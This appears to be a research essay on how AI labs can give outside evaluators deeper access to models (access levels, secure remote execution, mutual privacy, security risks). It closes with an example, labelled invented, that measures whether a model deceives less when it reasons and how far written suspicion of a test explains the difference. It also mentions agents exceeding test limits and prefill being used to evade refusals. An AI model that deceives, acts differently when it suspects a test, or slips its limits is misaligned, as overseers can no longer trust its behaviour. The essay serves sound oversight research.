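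Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to the model's internals. An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs can bias the result. The auditor may also misjudge causes. If a model lies more often in dilemmas that mention a bonus, the cause may be money or something else those prompts share. Under their proposed "de facto white-box" access, the auditor could suppress the model's internal representation of money and see whether the lying stops.

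In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines controls, information and time:

- **AL1, black-box:** queries, raw reasoning traces, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version and a switch for the classifiers. The evaluator also gets the system prompt, a list of safety measures and at least 20 business days.
- **AL2, grey-box:** everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, log probabilities, control over sampling, the classifiers' responses and a detailed description of the company's own tests.
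- **AL3, white-box:** everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, direct access to the classifiers, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

The company would choose a level according to the model's risk. AL1 might suit a minor update, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the test results. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. OpenAI once sold fine-tuning and log probabilities to ordinary customers, which supports their view.

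Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the EU Code's term "best practice" and AL2 to "the state of the art", based partly on access labs have already given, and they expect the levels to change as companies' practices do. This is a weakness in the scheme because labs can lower a standard that follows current practice if they withdraw controls, as several did in 2026.

Harrington and Vermeulen focus on who decides which researchers get access. They cite research that found a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes, so they ask policymakers to create an independently mediated programme. Vetted researchers could use a research API, a system that answers set queries, or a terminal at the lab. Harrington and Vermeulen also want the filters around a model to stay stable and documented.

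They warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses. They advise testing the safety of a deployed product through its ordinary interface and keeping the research interface for questions that need deeper access.

| Design | What the researcher gets | Who approves | Where it runs | What leaves the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API (Bucknall and Trager) | Log probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning, stable versions, model families | A board independent of the lab's own research | The lab's commercial service or a separate one | Outputs, probabilities and some facts about the model |
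| De facto white-box access (Casper and colleagues) | Any computation on the model | Left open | The lab's servers | Results, but no parameters |
| AL1 to AL3 (Charnock and colleagues) | Controls, documents and time, in three steps | The lab, according to the model's risk | The lab's API or premises | Outputs and, at higher levels, internal values and documents |
| Mediated programme (Harrington and Vermeulen) | Deeper access to models, internal data and documents | An independent mediator | A research API, a query system or a terminal at the lab | Whatever the confidentiality terms allow |

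### Running experiments without handing over the weights

The most direct method is remote execution. The researcher writes a program, and the lab runs it on the model and returns only the agreed results. Bucknall and Trager describe a version from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. In that version, the researcher first writes and debugs the program on a mock system with fake components and data. The finished program then runs on the real system.

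An interface that runs the researcher's program on the lab's side can send back far less data than one that returns raw activations. Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token at each layer with 16,000 numbers of two bytes each. The activations for one 500-token answer take up 1.6 gigabytes (500 × 100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes), and those for 10,000 answers take up 16 terabytes. If the program instead reduces each answer to a single score for "suspects a test", all 10,000 scores fit in a small file. Returning only the scores also protects the lab's weights, since anyone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct them, as Bucknall and Trager note.

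A cap on outgoing data makes theft harder still. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists such caps among its safeguards. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take nearly three years. The text of 10,000 answers is about 20 megabytes, so the limit would barely affect a study of the model's behaviour.

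A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer's hardware that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect a model's parameters during remote tests, but in March 2025 they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. Another option, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

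Labs can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular record is in the data. This would suit searches of training data. If each document changes a count by at most one, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 documents. That would barely affect a count of 3,000 stories about deceptive AI, but it would hide whether three specific documents are present. At ε = 1, it falls to about 1.4 documents, but privacy is weaker.

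Query limits and logs are much simpler, and labs already use both. A limit slows distillation, and a log lets the lab find out afterwards who did what. But a log also gives the lab a complete copy of the researcher's tests.

### When the evaluator also has secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defines this conflict with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

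P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In a study of deception, the evaluator might need raw reasoning traces that the lab hides. The lab might also want to see the evaluator's hidden test dilemmas, so that it can check what people do with its model.

Evaluators have good reasons for secrecy. If test questions end up in the training data, a later model may score well because it has memorised them. A company that knows the scoring method can also improve the score without improving the model. The paper compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and changed how they ran. An AI company wouldn't need to detect the test this way, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

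The risk of revealing a test to the lab has already affected published results. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's API. Some labs offer not to store a customer's requests, but the customer may have no way to check. Approved remote execution, in which the lab runs a researcher's program, can increase the risk if the lab has to read the program first, because the program may reveal what the test measures.

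The paper suggests a neutral intermediary that can see both the lab's and the evaluator's information and tells each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but labs would have to give up some control. Enclaves could eventually do the same job. In an early demonstration, researchers used one to run a benchmark privately, but the evaluator still learned the model's architecture.

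Secrecy also has a drawback for the evaluation. Anthropic said after an early audit by METR (then called ARC) that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The paper argues that a lab can give evaluators more information about the model without seeing their tests. Some evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the lab already knows, but their findings will be more independent.

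### Security objections

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a detailed study of the security risks in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. They identify seven risks:

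- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the lab trained it
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Any of these could lead to someone using the model to cause harm.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They rate even ordinary queries "high" for jailbreaks and "medium" for theft. They rate the ability to read a model's internals "high" for theft and accidental exposure. The ability to change those internals gets the highest ratings overall, including "high" for manipulation, jailbreaks and harmful use. The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect them to change with context.

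In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending researchers the weights, but not against remote access, which keeps the weights at the lab.

The ratings for changing a model's internals also depend on how the lab sets up the access. Hurel and colleagues define manipulation as a lasting change that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Fine-tuning a private copy doesn't affect other users, and steering lasts only while the model processes the researcher's request. With isolated copies, the main remaining danger is that the researcher, or someone who has stolen their login, misuses the altered model.

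Hurel and colleagues want everyone to use the same terms, so they adopt Charnock and colleagues' three levels. But they place raw traces and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A lab that promised AL1 could therefore withhold raw traces and still satisfy Hurel and colleagues' definition. An access agreement would be clearer if it listed each control by name.

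The analysis also covers only risks that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, and leaves out harm from the model's own misbehaviour. Two months later, OpenAI and UK AISI were dealing with agents that had gone beyond the limits of outside tests. A research interface should therefore block internet access unless a study needs it. Studies in which the model only answers written questions do not need it.

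Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few lab employees may know how to set up secure access, and that long evaluations can delay a release. They suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person at each lab. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak support for AL3, because a company can find it worthwhile to grant shallow access and still lose more than it gains by granting deep access.

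Most of the safeguards in the next table come from Hurel and colleagues. Each one makes some research harder:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Cost to the research | A way to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each program | Theft of weights or activations | Exploratory work has to wait for every approval | Approve common types of analysis in advance |
| Query limits | Distillation | Rare behaviour may go undetected | Set the limit from the study's sample size |
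| Review of query patterns | Distillation and misuse | The lab may learn the tests | Let an intermediary do the review |
| Deletion of data after the study | Leaks from the evaluator | Nobody can recheck the analysis | Keep an archive with the intermediary |
| Access that ends automatically | Misuse of forgotten accounts | Follow-up tests need a new application | Offer a short renewal for replications |
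| Access limited to one task | Searches for unrelated secrets | The team can't pursue a surprising result | Allow quick amendments |
| Fast private reports of dangerous abilities | Publication of a method attackers could use | Publication may be delayed | Set a deadline for the lab's response |

### A specification for each control

None of the four designs explicitly lists prefill or a switch that turns off reasoning. Both should be simple for a lab to build, because in each case the researcher supplies some of the model's tokens and the model continues from there. To turn off reasoning, the researcher supplies an empty or one-line trace, as in Green and colleagues' study. Editing a trace works the same way, so one well-guarded feature could provide all three controls.

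| Control | Question it opens | Main risk | Safeguard | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | Would the model deceive less if it answered at once? | The model may malfunction and mislead the researcher | Check that it still understands the task | *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for adjustable reasoning effort, but not explicitly for an off switch |
| Classifiers off | How does the model respond to prompts that are normally blocked? | Help with weapons or hacking | An isolated environment without internet access | Charnock and colleagues (AL1) |
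| Raw traces | Does the model plan the deception in writing? | Distillation | Score traces at the lab and export only a few | Charnock and colleagues (AL1); Davies and Bearman |
| Log probabilities | How likely was the deceptive answer when the model chose the honest one? | Clues to the model's size and architecture | Return probabilities only for answers named in advance | Bucknall and Trager; Charnock and colleagues (AL2) |
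| Prefill | Will the model correct a lie it has apparently begun? | Evasion of refusals | Allow only approved openings | The O'Reilly article on withdrawn controls |
| Fine-tuning | Which training examples make the model deceptive? | A harmful version of the model | Keep a private copy on the lab's servers and delete it afterwards | Bucknall and Trager; Charnock and colleagues (AL2) |
| Activations | Does unwritten suspicion of a test affect the answer? | Reconstruction of the weights | Run the analysis at the lab and return only scores | Casper and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues (AL3) |
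| Frozen snapshots | Does the finding hold when another team repeats the study? | The cost of running old models | Run them in scheduled sessions | Bucknall and Trager; Harrington and Vermeulen |

### Illustration: does reasoning increase deception?

This example and its results are invented. A university team wants to know whether reasoning makes Claude Fable 5.2 recommend deception more often. It writes 500 dilemmas like those of Yuan and colleagues, each with an honest option and a deceptive one.

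In its application, the team asks for a frozen snapshot, a reasoning switch, log probabilities for "A" and "B", editable raw traces, and for the classifiers to be turned off. It doesn't ask for fine-tuning or activations. An independent board approves the project and records the planned analysis, so the team can't later change its main measure to get a more striking result. An intermediary checks the dilemmas for dangerous content and tells Anthropic only that they passed.

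Fable 5.2 always reasons in normal use, so switching reasoning off might confuse it. To check this before the main test, the team asks simple questions about each dilemma, such as who did the analysis the manager praised. The model answers 97% correctly without reasoning and 99% with it, so confusion is unlikely to explain a large difference in honesty. Beforehand, the team also sends 200 ordinary prompts through both the research interface and the public API, with the same settings, to look for signs that they run different models.

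**Measurement.** Without reasoning, the team sends each dilemma twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities of the deceptive option. With reasoning, it collects 20 traces per dilemma, ten in each order, and averages the probabilities that follow them. The effect of reasoning is the average difference over all N dilemmas:

Δ = (1/N) Σ [p_on(d) − p_off(d)]

Here p_on(d) and p_off(d) are the probabilities of deception on dilemma d with reasoning on and off. The 10,000 runs with reasoning would cost about $800 at Fable 5.2's public price if each used 2,000 output tokens.

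Reasoning makes the model more honest in this test. It lowers the average probability of deception from 20% to 14%, so Δ is −6 percentage points. The differences for individual dilemmas have a standard deviation of 32 points, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points (32/√500) and a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to −3.2. More traces per dilemma would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the variation is between dilemmas.

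If the classifiers had been on, they would have blocked 25 of the 500 dilemmas. Blocking that 5% could have shifted the average in either condition by up to five points, almost as much as the whole effect.

The model might be more honest after reasoning because it has had time to think about the people involved or to suspect a test. In this example, 40% of the traces mention a possible test. When the team removes those passages and lets the model answer again, the overall rate of deception rises from 14% to 18%. The rate stays at 14% when the team instead removes passages of the same length about other things. Written suspicion therefore seems to account for about four of the six percentage points. To test for unwritten suspicion, the team would need to steer activations, which would require a second application.

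**Publication.** The answers, their probabilities and the counts leave the lab, along with 20 traces that Anthropic has cleared for quotation. The other traces stay on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has 30 business days to identify confidential information and can't object to the conclusion. The team publishes 250 dilemmas and keeps the other 250 private for tests of future models.

On the public API, the same study breaks down at most of its steps:

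| Step | Public API for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Start the study | Works without an application |
| Keep the dilemmas from the lab | Fails: Anthropic's servers receive every prompt |
| Turn reasoning off | Fails |
| Read the probability of deception | Fails: the team has to count repeated answers |
| Get answers to blocked dilemmas | Fails |
| Count the traces that mention a test | Fails: the team sees summaries at most |
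| Edit the traces and rerun the answers | Fails |
| Publish the result | Works without prior review by the lab |
| Repeat the study | Partly works: the model remains available until retirement, but an unlinked team can't reuse the original reasoning |

The public API is better in that the team can start at once and publish without the lab's review, but they could only use it to compare levels of reasoning effort. If deception were 14% at both low and max effort, the team might conclude that reasoning had no effect, even though it had lowered deception from 20%.

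A second team then repeats the study on the frozen snapshot, using the 250 private dilemmas, and finds a difference of −5 points, with an interval from −9 to −1. The second team can also load the first team's stored traces and check whether removing the same passages has the same effect. When Anthropic releases a successor to Fable 5.2, both teams can run the private dilemmas on the old and new models in the same week.
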